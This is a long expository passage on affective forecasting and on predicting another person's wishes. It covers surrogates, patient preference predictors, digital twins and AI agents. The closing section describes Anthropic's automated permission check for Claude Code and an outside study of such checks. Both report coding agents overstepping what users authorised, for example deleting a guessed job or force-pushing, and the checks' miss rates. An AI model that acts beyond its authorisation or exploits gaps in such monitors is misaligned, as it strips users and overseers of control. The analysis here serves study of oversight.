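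The same thing can happen when people predict for someone else. In another experiment, participants who had been given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while those without one would pay $1.85. The experimenters then rewarded each side for guessing the other's price accurately. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Applying the formula to these prices gives an α of about 0.45 in both directions, so each side's guess moved only a little over halfway from its own price to the other's.

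Unlike the impact bias, projection bias can make people expect too weak a reaction. After a good dinner, the traveller might tell her assistant that she wouldn't mind spending a night at the airport. A program that relies on her statement will repeat her mistake, even though it doesn't get tired or hungry itself.

### Forecasts for someone else

Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009), in *Empathic forecasting*, found the impact bias in forecasts for other people too. In three studies, people overestimated how much an emotional event would affect someone else, whether a friend or a stranger, even when they had other sources of information. A delegate may therefore overestimate the principal's reaction despite not having to live through the event.

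Pollmann and Finkenauer also compared these forecasts with the other person's own prediction and with what she later felt. The forecasts agreed more closely with her prediction than with her feelings. A delegate can therefore understand a principal's expectations quite well and still share her error. If the principal thinks a wasted ticket would ruin her week, her agreement with the delegate's forecast is poor evidence that the forecast is right.

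Agents may overestimate how strongly a principal will react because they overestimate how strongly they would react themselves. According to Van Boven et al., people predict another person's reaction by imagining their own and then adjusting for how the other person differs. Any exaggeration in the imagined reaction would carry over into the prediction unless the adjustment happened to correct it.

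It is less clear whether people overestimate others' reactions more than their own. *"How long will I suffer?" versus "How long will you suffer?"* (2008) presents evidence that people expect others' distress to last longer than their own, because they know their own ways of coping but not other people's. But Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, cite their earlier work, in which people expected an illness to affect their own happiness more than other people's. The findings may differ because the studies asked about different events or asked different questions.

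People also misjudge feelings that others already have. In seven studies with 2,866 participants, Genzer et al. (2025) found that people rated others' emotions, especially negative ones, as more intense than the people feeling them did. This happened in text, on video and in live conversation, and with romantic partners as well as strangers. An observer at breakfast might therefore overestimate how annoyed the traveller already is.

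Knowing a little about someone can make predictions of their feelings less accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Stereotypes Skew Our Predictions of Others' Pains and Pleasures* describes research on predictions of how people would feel if their party won or lost an American midterm election. Predictions about an unidentified "person" were close to what voters reported, but they became more extreme and less accurate when the forecaster knew which party the person supported. The same happened with football fans before a game between Harvard and Yale. An agent that knows only a few labels for its principal could make a similar mistake and predict the reactions of a typical fan or partisan instead of someone who also has other things to think about.

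### Living with an illness

Healthy people's forecasts about illness are among the best-documented examples of the bias. Coleman's 2022 review for the Happier Lives Institute, *Affective forecasting*, reports the first two comparisons in the table, and Loewenstein and colleagues report the third.

| Condition and scale | Healthy people about themselves | Patients about themselves | Healthy people imagining the condition |
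|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis; mood from −2 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Diabetes, asthma and three other chronic conditions; happiness from 1 to 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Dialysis; quality of life from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health) | — | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Patients make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much better they would feel if they were healthy. The dialysis patients in the first row thought their mood would average 1.2 if they were well, but healthy people's mood averaged 0.8. In another study, people waiting for a kidney transplant expected it to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100, but a year after the operation they put the improvement at 15.

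Patients may use the scale differently, so that a 6 from someone on dialysis means less than a 6 from someone in good health. But when researchers made the scales more precise, the gap between patients' ratings and healthy people's forecasts grew. Selection could explain part of the gap, since patients who find dialysis unbearable may stop it and die, leaving the more contented ones to answer. Neither possibility makes the healthy people's forecasts look accurate.

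The remedy for focalism seems to work less well for predictions about disability. When researchers asked healthy people to think about the parts of life that a disability would leave unchanged, their forecasts did not improve and sometimes became gloomier. Asking them to think about how people adapt did help, which suggests that the main error is failing to foresee adaptation.

But people don't adapt to everything. Coleman argues that chronic pain and mental illness keep drawing attention, so people tend to underestimate the harm these conditions do over time. Hope can also keep people from adapting. Patients with a reversible ostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, were less satisfied with their lives than patients whose ostomy was permanent. A surrogate who had read only about adaptation to dialysis might be far too optimistic about severe depression.

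None of these studies tested surrogates' decisions, so applying them to a refusal of treatment is an inference. Suppose a man said while healthy that he would refuse dialysis because it would make him miserable, and his wife, also healthy, agreed that it would. If she later refuses it for him, both of them may have relied on the same bad forecast, and nobody will find out, because he won't live long enough to adapt. If she accepts dialysis, she can still stop it later, which is a reason to consider trying it, at least when his refusal was based on a prediction of misery.

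The argument is much weaker if he had another reason, such as not wanting to depend on a machine even if he would be cheerful. Evidence about patients' moods doesn't show that such a reason is mistaken. It is also of little use for coma or advanced dementia, which surrogates often have to consider, because patients in those conditions can't tell researchers how they feel.

### What the forecasting question asks

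Some psychologists think researchers have exaggerated the impact bias. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) attributes much of it to how researchers word their questions. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues found that most participants thought the first question asked how they would feel when thinking about the event. Someone who reads it that way will appear to have overestimated her reaction, even if she was right about the question she thought she was answering.

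Levine and colleagues also combined the results of earlier studies and found that people reliably overestimated their feelings only when researchers asked the general question and left a delay after the event. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis had left out many contrary studies, miscoded some others, and averaged conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine's group answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern was the same with or without the changes their critics wanted.

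The football study is open to Levine's criticism, because the fans predicted their general happiness after a win and then rated it on a form that mentioned the game only later. The diary may have helped simply by making clear that the question was about the whole day. The job rejection result is harder to explain this way, because the women gave their first ratings just after reading the letter, when they were presumably thinking about it, and still felt much less bad than they had predicted.

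Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, separated questions that earlier research had combined. They studied 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted the intensity of their emotion about the event fairly well. They were worse at predicting how often they would feel it and how much it would affect their overall mood, and their overestimate of the effect on mood grew as time passed.

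Take some invented numbers for the traveller. She predicts that the wasted $600 will annoy her at a strength of 6 out of 10 whenever she thinks of it, and that she will be thinking of it for 20% of the following week. She is right about the strength, but thinks of it only 2% of the time. If the effect on her mood is roughly the strength multiplied by the share of time, she predicted

6 × 0.20 = 1.2,

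when the true figure was

6 × 0.02 = 0.12.

An assistant should expect her to answer near 6 if someone asks about the ticket, because the question will remind her of it, but it should expect the ticket to have hardly any effect on her week. If it confuses these two predictions, it may wake her at three in the morning to prevent a harm she would barely notice. People usually give a later verdict when asked about the event, so an agent predicting approval may need to correct less for the impact bias than one predicting well-being.

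*Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examines how accurately people forecast both their emotional reactions to the election and changes in their enduring psychological traits. An agent predicting whether a principal will approve of or regret a decision much later needs both kinds of forecast, since a principal whose traits have changed may judge by different standards.

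### Asking people who have been through it

One remedy is to ask people who are living through the event how they feel, instead of imagining it. Psychologists call this surrogation, though the people they ask are not medical surrogates. Walsh and Ayton describe a speed-dating experiment in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a date with a particular man. Their predictions were more accurate when they saw another woman's rating of her date with him than when they saw his profile. Yet 75% of participants believed the profile would be the better guide.

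In real life, people who hear how others feel about something usually also know what it is. Walsh and Ayton tested whether people use both kinds of information. They asked 639 people, nearly all British students, to imagine a diagnosis and predict their happiness a year later. One group read a description of kidney failure and dialysis. A second group read only that ten people who had lived with the unnamed condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average. A third group read both.

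People who read only the description predicted the least happiness. Those who also saw the patients' rating predicted more, and those who saw only the rating predicted the most, though still significantly less than 6.5. In further experiments, people still discounted the patients' experience when Walsh and Ayton changed the number of patients behind the rating or lengthened the scale.

Walsh and Ayton's explanation is that people think they are different from others, and that a description helps them imagine how. The students had some reason to be cautious about the 6.5 rating, since it came from only ten patients, and students with an average age of 21 might well expect to cope differently. None of the students became ill, so the rating is only an estimate of how they would have felt. But the added description moved their predictions further from what patients had reported, even though those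 patients knew far more about dialysis than the description could convey.

An agent acting for someone else could use the same remedy. Before deciding that a patient would hate dialysis, a surrogate could ask several people who are on it. An AI agent could draw on reports from thousands of dialysis patients, and it has no obvious reason to think its principal is special. It would still have to decide how much weight to give those reports against what it knows about its principal.

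### Whether language models overpredict feelings

Language models can already forecast someone's feelings on request. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's satisfaction with life. The descriptions included income, health, employment and how free the person felt, among other things. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.37 for ordinary statistical regression, which had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same survey.

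Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that all four models overstated how much unemployment and poor health lower people's satisfaction, which resembles healthy people's mistake about patients. But the models also understated the effects of income and of feeling free. They may give too much weight to whatever people write about most, such as the misery of losing a job. The models were small, and developers have since replaced them. They were also estimating how satisfied people were at the time of the survey, whereas the impact bias is about predicting how someone will react to an event.

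Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, came closer to reactions. They asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12, from −50 for very unhappy to 50 for very happy. They then fitted curves of the form

rating = β × (amount)^ρ

to the answers, separately for gains and losses. With ρ at 1, doubling the sum doubles the feeling. A standard estimate for people, based on their choices, is about 0.88, which makes £12 feel about 37 times as strong as 20 pence. When the nine models trained to follow instructions rated one sum at a time, ρ lay between 0.01 and 0.37. At 0.2, £12 feels only 2.3 times as strong as 20 pence.

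The models often gave tiny sums nearly the highest possible rating. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 38 out of 50 for winning between 20 pence and £2, but only about −10 for losing the same amounts. Eight of the nine models clearly rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people rate the two about equally in this kind of experiment. If an agent predicted a user's feelings in the same way, it would exaggerate her delight at a small saving far more than her annoyance at a small waste.

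The ratings also depended on how Marks and Vollberg asked for them. When two of the models rated all the sums in a single list, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts. An agent deciding whether to spend $600 might therefore give a more measured forecast if it also rated the loss of $6 and $6,000. But proportional ratings aren't necessarily accurate, because people's feelings don't rise in strict proportion to money.

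Neither study tests whether a model overpredicts how strongly a particular user will react. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had no event to predict from. Marks and Vollberg asked the models to answer in the first person and had no later feelings to compare the answers with. They suggest asking models about a user's feelings as a next step.

The text that models learn from gives a plausible reason to expect them to show the impact bias, though this is only a hypothesis. People write about events mostly when they are looking forward to them, dreading them or have just been through them. A fan may post about a defeat on Saturday night but is unlikely to post on Tuesday that he has not thought about it all day. A model trained on such text would learn from many forecasts and fresh reactions but few records of feelings that had faded. Marks and Vollberg similarly attribute the models' enthusiasm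 about gains to human writing, where positive words are more common than negative ones. In support, they found the same pattern in a model trained only on text, without the later training that makes models agreeable.

Models also learn from memoirs, patients' forums and psychology textbooks that describe the impact bias, so they may have learned to correct for it or even overcorrect. If the hypothesis is right, a model's forecasts should be fairly accurate for the first hours after an event and increasingly exaggerated for the weeks that follow. They should also improve when the model is given reports written long after the event.

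## Predicting one person rather than the average person

A model trained on thousands of later reports from dialysis patients could probably forecast how a typical patient will feel after a year. But a surrogate is deciding for one man, who may not be typical. If she relies on the typical answer, he gets the treatment most people in his position would want, whether or not he wants it. A predictor can be wrong about every atypical person and still score well on average.

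Suppose 100 patients say whether they would want doctors to restart their hearts after a severe stroke, and 80 would refuse. One predictor answers "refuse" for everyone. Another uses evidence about each patient and is right about three quarters of the people in both groups, those who would refuse and those who would not.

| Predictor | Right about the 80 who would refuse | Right about the 20 who would accept | Overall accuracy |
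|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" for everyone | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Evidence about each patient | 60 | 15 | 75% |

The blanket answer scores higher, although it contains no information about any particular patient. The other predictor identifies 35 patients as wanting resuscitation, and 15 of them (43%) do, compared with 20% of the whole group. Most of the 35 would still refuse, so the prediction alone isn't enough to act on, but it gives a doctor good reason to look for more evidence before letting one of them die.

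### One rule for every patient

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested how well someone could predict patients' wishes without knowing the patients. They started from opinion surveys, including one in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. From these surveys they made a single rule, which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that he will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise.

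The researchers then applied the rule to cases that earlier studies had put to patients and their surrogates. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are well above surrogates' usual 68%, probably because most of the cases kept for the comparison were familiar situations such as coma. Many case descriptions didn't include the odds of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal whenever the description sounded bad.

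Even so, surrogates, many of whom had known the patient for decades, predicted no more accurately than a simple rule. But the two may make different mistakes. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want treatment in a coma, whereas surrogates may recognise some of these people but make more mistakes about patients with more typical wishes. If so, a doctor who consulted both could do better than with either alone.

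Shalowitz and colleagues expected a computer to improve on the rule by taking account of traits such as age, sex, education and religion. If 90% of people like the patient would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, that would be strong evidence that he would refuse them too. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed this in 2014 as a "patient preference predictor". According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted large surveys to record people's circumstances, attitudes and relevant experiences, along with their wishes in hypothetical medical cases.

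More than a decade later, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first working version, built from a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its developers trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added details of the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners.

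The partners predicted for people in the same sample, so this comparison is fairer than one with the older 68% figure. But it covers only one medical question, and the accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many people gave the more common answer. If 65% wanted resuscitation, for example, predicting "yes" for everyone would be within six points of the best model's accuracy.

### Whose reasons the prediction uses

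Some critics object to such predictors even if they are accurate. Suppose a hospital withdraws treatment from a retired engineer because most men of his age and education would refuse it. He might well have refused too, but the decision rests on other men's wishes. The critics say respecting him means basing the decision on his own values.

This objection is strong if a statistic replaces evidence about the engineer. It is weaker if nobody knows what he valued, because then the alternative is a guess, and a relative's guess may reflect her own wishes more than his.

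In 2024, Brian Earp and others, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised predictor to meet the objection. They would fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on text by or about the patient. This could include emails, health records, interviews, questionnaires and perhaps social media posts. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, call the result a "digital psychological twin" and say they are still working on a detailed prototype.

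NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a related system that the National University of Singapore is developing. The system takes people through medical scenarios while they can still answer, rather than searching their old emails. It learns how they weigh a longer life against comfort, independence and not being a burden to others, and how those priorities change with circumstances. It then suggests a choice in a new scenario and shows which values led to it. An early prototype's choices matched participants' own 86.7% of the time.

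That figure is promising, but its meaning depends on how often the participants agreed with one another and how well their relatives would have done on the same scenarios. It isn't directly comparable to the 68% for surrogates, which came from different people answering different questions.

There is some evidence that a person's answers to a few dilemmas can predict their next answer fairly well. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this with moral judgements about who should receive a kidney. A small neural network trained on 20 of a person's choices predicted further choices with 82% accuracy when the person had to choose, and 76% when the person could remain undecided. But language models that were given the same 20 examples in their prompts improved little or not at all, so they failed to use the information the examples contained about the person.

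Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict patients' choices between treatments. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used GPT-4 and 50 synthetic patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in things such as expected survival, health limitations and cost. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues put the accuracy of such predictions at about 70% for average choices, and say it is unclear whether the models can predict how individuals differ.

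### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor doesn't solve the problem it was meant to solve. If the patient's messages contain evidence about the decision, the family would do better to read that evidence directly. If the messages contain none, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. It is then a statistical predictor again, but a more misleading one, because the family believes the answer came from the patient's own words, and the model might even imitate his way of talking.

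Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, she told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A fine-tuned model would probably give the right answer, but it would leave out that the message was recent and part of a long, serious conversation, which is what makes it convincing. In another version, the model still gives an answer even though nothing Alice wrote bears on the question.

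In a third version, Alice spent most of her life in a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often said so to her family. She has recently begun to doubt this, but has told only a friend. The model will probably repeat the view that appears most often in her messages. That answer would be typical of Alice's past rather than of the population, and it could be just as wrong.

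Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool. For example, a doctor asks whether the patient would want life support, and the tool returns passages for and against it from her messages, each with its date and source. The family and doctors then decide what the passages mean.

But evidence comes in degrees, so the choice between "unhelpful" and "unnecessary" is less stark than the title implies. Suppose Alice never mentioned life support but left hundreds of remarks about hating to depend on people, fearing death and wanting to see her children grow up. No single remark settles what she would want, though together they might make one answer much more likely. The search tool could find them, but somebody would still have to combine them into a judgement. If her relatives do this, their own wishes may influence the result, and only an experiment could show whether they predict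 her wishes better than a model would.

The search tool seems clearly better for the church version, because the dates and recipients of the messages matter so much. But it would also show Alice's family the doubts she had been hiding from them. Marchegiani accepts that privacy is a serious problem and suggests that an impartial person could review the results first.

Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's article, so it answers earlier critics, but parts of it bear on her argument. They point out that a language model can give reasons with its predictions, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. The family could then decide how much weight to give the email. If the email is real, this brings the predictor close to Marchegiani's search tool. She doubts that anyone can reliably trace a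 fine-tuned model's answer to a particular message, so a safer design would search first and base its prediction on what it found.

Some critics wanted certainty that a decision matches the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that no surrogate can offer this, and that a predictor only has to improve on what happens now. A model no better than a typical surrogate could still help a patient who has no surrogate. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on hypothetical cases, as in the surrogate studies. Where possible, they also suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity and after they regain it, although their wishes may have changed by then.

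Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to develop the Swiss predictor, objected that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the most common opinion in its original training data. Earp and colleagues give a similar reply to this objection, saying that it depends on how developers fine-tune the model and that people should build such models to find out.

### What patients and surrogates want from it

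In workshops where people trained a prototype agent for advance care planning, the most promising role to emerge was advocate. The agent would speak for the patient in conversations about care and adapt over time while respecting the patient's values. It could do this fairly easily while the patient was well enough to correct it, but afterwards it would have to rely on the last version of the patient's values it had learned.

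Surrogates are more protective of their own role. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, and the other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Participants commonly thought that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

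### Digital twins and the 85% figure

Earp's group and Marchegiani both discuss an experiment by Park and colleagues, in which an AI system interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer survey questions as that person would. A model used this way is called a digital twin. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the twins' relative accuracy was about 85%.

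This does not mean that they gave the right answer 85% of the time. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, explain that Park and colleagues had participants answer the same questions again two weeks later. They then divided each twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which the person had repeated their own answers. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin's relative accuracy is

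0.68 / 0.80 = 85%.

Marchegiani gives the figure as 84% and treats it as the share of preferences the twins inferred correctly, which overstates their accuracy. Earp and colleagues say that the twins' accuracy approaches people's own consistency, but a score of 85% means it was still about 15% lower. Kinzinger and Hartmann also report that twins built from interviews alone scored 83%, while twins given only demographic facts scored 74%.

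Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test with digital twins of real Americans, each based on the person's answers to more than 500 questions about topics including personality, reasoning and spending. People and their twins answered new questions in 19 preregistered studies, which covered 164 outcomes on topics ranging from online privacy to hiring by algorithm.

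The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows how well the twins predict who will score higher than whom.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
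|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model 500 of a person's answers, rather than no information about them, raised accuracy by only 0.014. It improved the ranking of people more, though the correlation was still weak. Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how both can happen. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while one with full information might predict 3 and 5. The second model ranks them correctly but is no more accurate, because each prediction is still off by one point. Correct ranking could be enough for a company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something,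 but not for an agent deciding whether one principal would accept a price.

The researchers describe five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Starke and Jox had feared that models would fall back in this way, although these twins worked from prompts rather than fine-tuning. The twins also stereotyped people, and their answers were closest of all to those of models that had only demographic facts.

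The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which gives some support to the surrogates' worry about bias. Their answers leaned towards certain opinions, such as trust in other people and acceptance of algorithms in hiring. The answers were also too rational and well informed, showing knowledge of marketplace fees, for instance, that real people often lacked. An agent with this last fault might assume that the traveller knew her new ticket was nonrefundable and had accepted the risk.

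Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, which is now old. But Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, other models, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data. None did better overall, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

### Why another study found better twins

Personal data improved predictions much more in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study. They built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey running since 1984, using up to 766 answers from each person. They then tested the twins on 183 other questions from the same survey. Across all versions, the highest accuracy was 78.8% and the highest correlation was 0.590. One model was 65% to 66% accurate without any personal information and 76.2% accurate with all the answers, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points, compared with the 1.4 points Peng and colleagues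 found.

The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Over a fifth of the German test questions concerned migration and integration, and most of the rest covered topics such as housing, work and income. Fewer than 4% were about attitudes, values or personality. A model given someone's occupation and household size can often infer other facts about their life. Predicting what they would think of a new situation, as Peng and colleagues' twins had to do, is harder and closer to what an agent has to do.

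In the German study, raw questions and answers gave more accurate predictions than a written summary of the person when the researchers used all the data. More answers generally improved accuracy, but the last quarter of them added little. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing questions at random.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, show how an average can hide the error described at the start of this section. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. Scores ran from 1 to 5. For openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, GPT-4's average error was 0.50. This was lower than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a large population, but higher than the 0.47 that another model, Gemma,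 got without seeing any posts.

When the researchers divided people by their real openness scores, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most people in the sample scored high, with a median of 4.25, so guessing that everyone is fairly open works well on average despite large errors for people who aren't. The models are old and the sample is small, but comparing errors across groups in this way would be useful for any predictor. GPT-4 did considerably better when given people's personality scores directly, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that its main difficulty was inferring people's personalities from their posts, rather than answering in character.

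### When the agent chooses

*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone for a particular user. The agents had more trouble with what the user wanted than with operating the phone. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the user-dependent decisions right, and it succeeded on 47.7% of tasks. If a task contains two independent decisions and an agent gets each right 69.4% of the time, it will get both right only 48% of the time. The agents also personalised less well on tasks where the instructions or the user's preferences departed from past habits.

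Even if a user would accept each of an agent's choices, the choices together may not resemble the user's own. In Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, GPT-4o made 50 choices between pairs of Facebook pages for each of 1,000 users. The user already followed both pages in every pair, so the agent was unlikely to pick something the user disliked. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised one had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared the agents' choices with random picks from the same pairs.

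Both agents favoured popular pages, which made users' choices less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one. But the personalised agent reduced the variety of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. These effects are small, though a user who delegated hundreds of choices might notice them.

The researchers then had 348 people choose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and had agents choose from the same lists. The generic agent's choices were again far less distinctive than people's own, but the personalised agent's were more distinctive, by 0.74 standard deviations. Personalised agents therefore made less distinctive choices than people only in the Facebook study. In this experiment, the personalised agent worked from a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, which may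 emphasise what is unusual about her and leave out that she also likes popular films. The agent would then overestimate how much she differs from the average person, which is a different error from predicting the average person's choices.

Compared with random selection from the list, the personalised agent again reduced the variety of topics more than the generic agent did (0.43 standard deviations versus 0.12).

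An agent can narrow someone's choices even if it understands her tastes perfectly. Suppose a woman watches a drama on 60% of evenings, a comedy on 30% and a documentary on 10%, in no particular order. An agent that tries to be right as often as possible will choose a drama every evening. It will match what she would have picked 60% of the time, and she will never see another comedy. If it chose each kind as often as she does, it would match her only

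0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%

of the time, but over a month she would see roughly the mixture of films she would have chosen herself.

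## Inferring permission, and deciding when to ask

The woman who watches a drama most evenings may enjoy the film the agent chose tonight and still object that it used her card to rent it. Knowing her tastes helps the agent predict whether she would like the film, but doesn't tell it whether she has allowed the purchase.

A user can permit an action without later approving of it, and can approve of one she never permitted. If she tells her agent to cancel her gym membership, she has allowed it to do so, even if the agent has good reason to think she will regret it within a month. An agent can predict what someone would like from her habits and the reactions of similar people, but to judge what she has allowed, it has to look at what she has told it and what people who give such instructions normally expect. A neighbour who finds a burst pipe may act on a guess about the absent owner's wishes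 because he can't reach her. Most agents can reach their principals, so they have less excuse for guessing.

### Reading permission from a conversation

Programming agents face this problem constantly, since one session can involve hundreds of commands. Claude Code's automated check replaces most approval prompts with a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without review. The model reviews most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page.

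The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward approval, or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the actions. It let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The check first compares an action with a list of dangerous types, such as irreversible deletion, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user has authorised. Anthropic instructs it to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had allowed it to cancel a job but not to guess which one, and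 the job might have been someone else's. Anthropic designed the check to block actions like this.

A quick first pass errs towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower second pass, which reasons about the case before deciding. In March 2026, Anthropic reported results for 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and for 52 real actions that had gone too far, each of which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged later.

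| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more overreach. The 17% miss rate is based on only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Because overreach is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. If one action in a thousand overreaches, the check would rightly block 83 out of 100,000 actions and wrongly block about 400. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

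In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the check treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite work on a shared server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the check treated that as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

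### When the request doesn't set the limits

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who are outside Anthropic, tested Claude Code's check and those in two other programming agents, Codex and Qwen Code. They used 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, deliberately worded to leave unclear what the agent was allowed to act on. The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets. The checks were also inconsistent. When the researchers submitted the same 24 overreaching actions to Claude Code's check three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16.

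Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had found while working, so bad judgement alone doesn't explain most of these misses. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. A careful colleague might have guessed it, since people don't usually want to delete each other's work. Nobody could have guessed some of the other limits, such as which part of the software the agent had to stay within.

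The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the checks judge the same actions again.

| Check | Overreach let through: limits unstated | Overreach let through: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

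Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, but using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. The agents also stopped proposing overreaching actions when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, with none in 384 runs. But the researchers took these limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, whereas a real user would probably forget some.

Codex's check still made some mistakes when its instructions included the user's limits. It gives each action separate ratings for how well the user has authorised it and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 overreaching actions a low rating for authorisation but still approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that their effects were small or reversible. Small or reversible effects may be a fair guide to how much the user would mind an action, but they don't mean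 she had allowed it.

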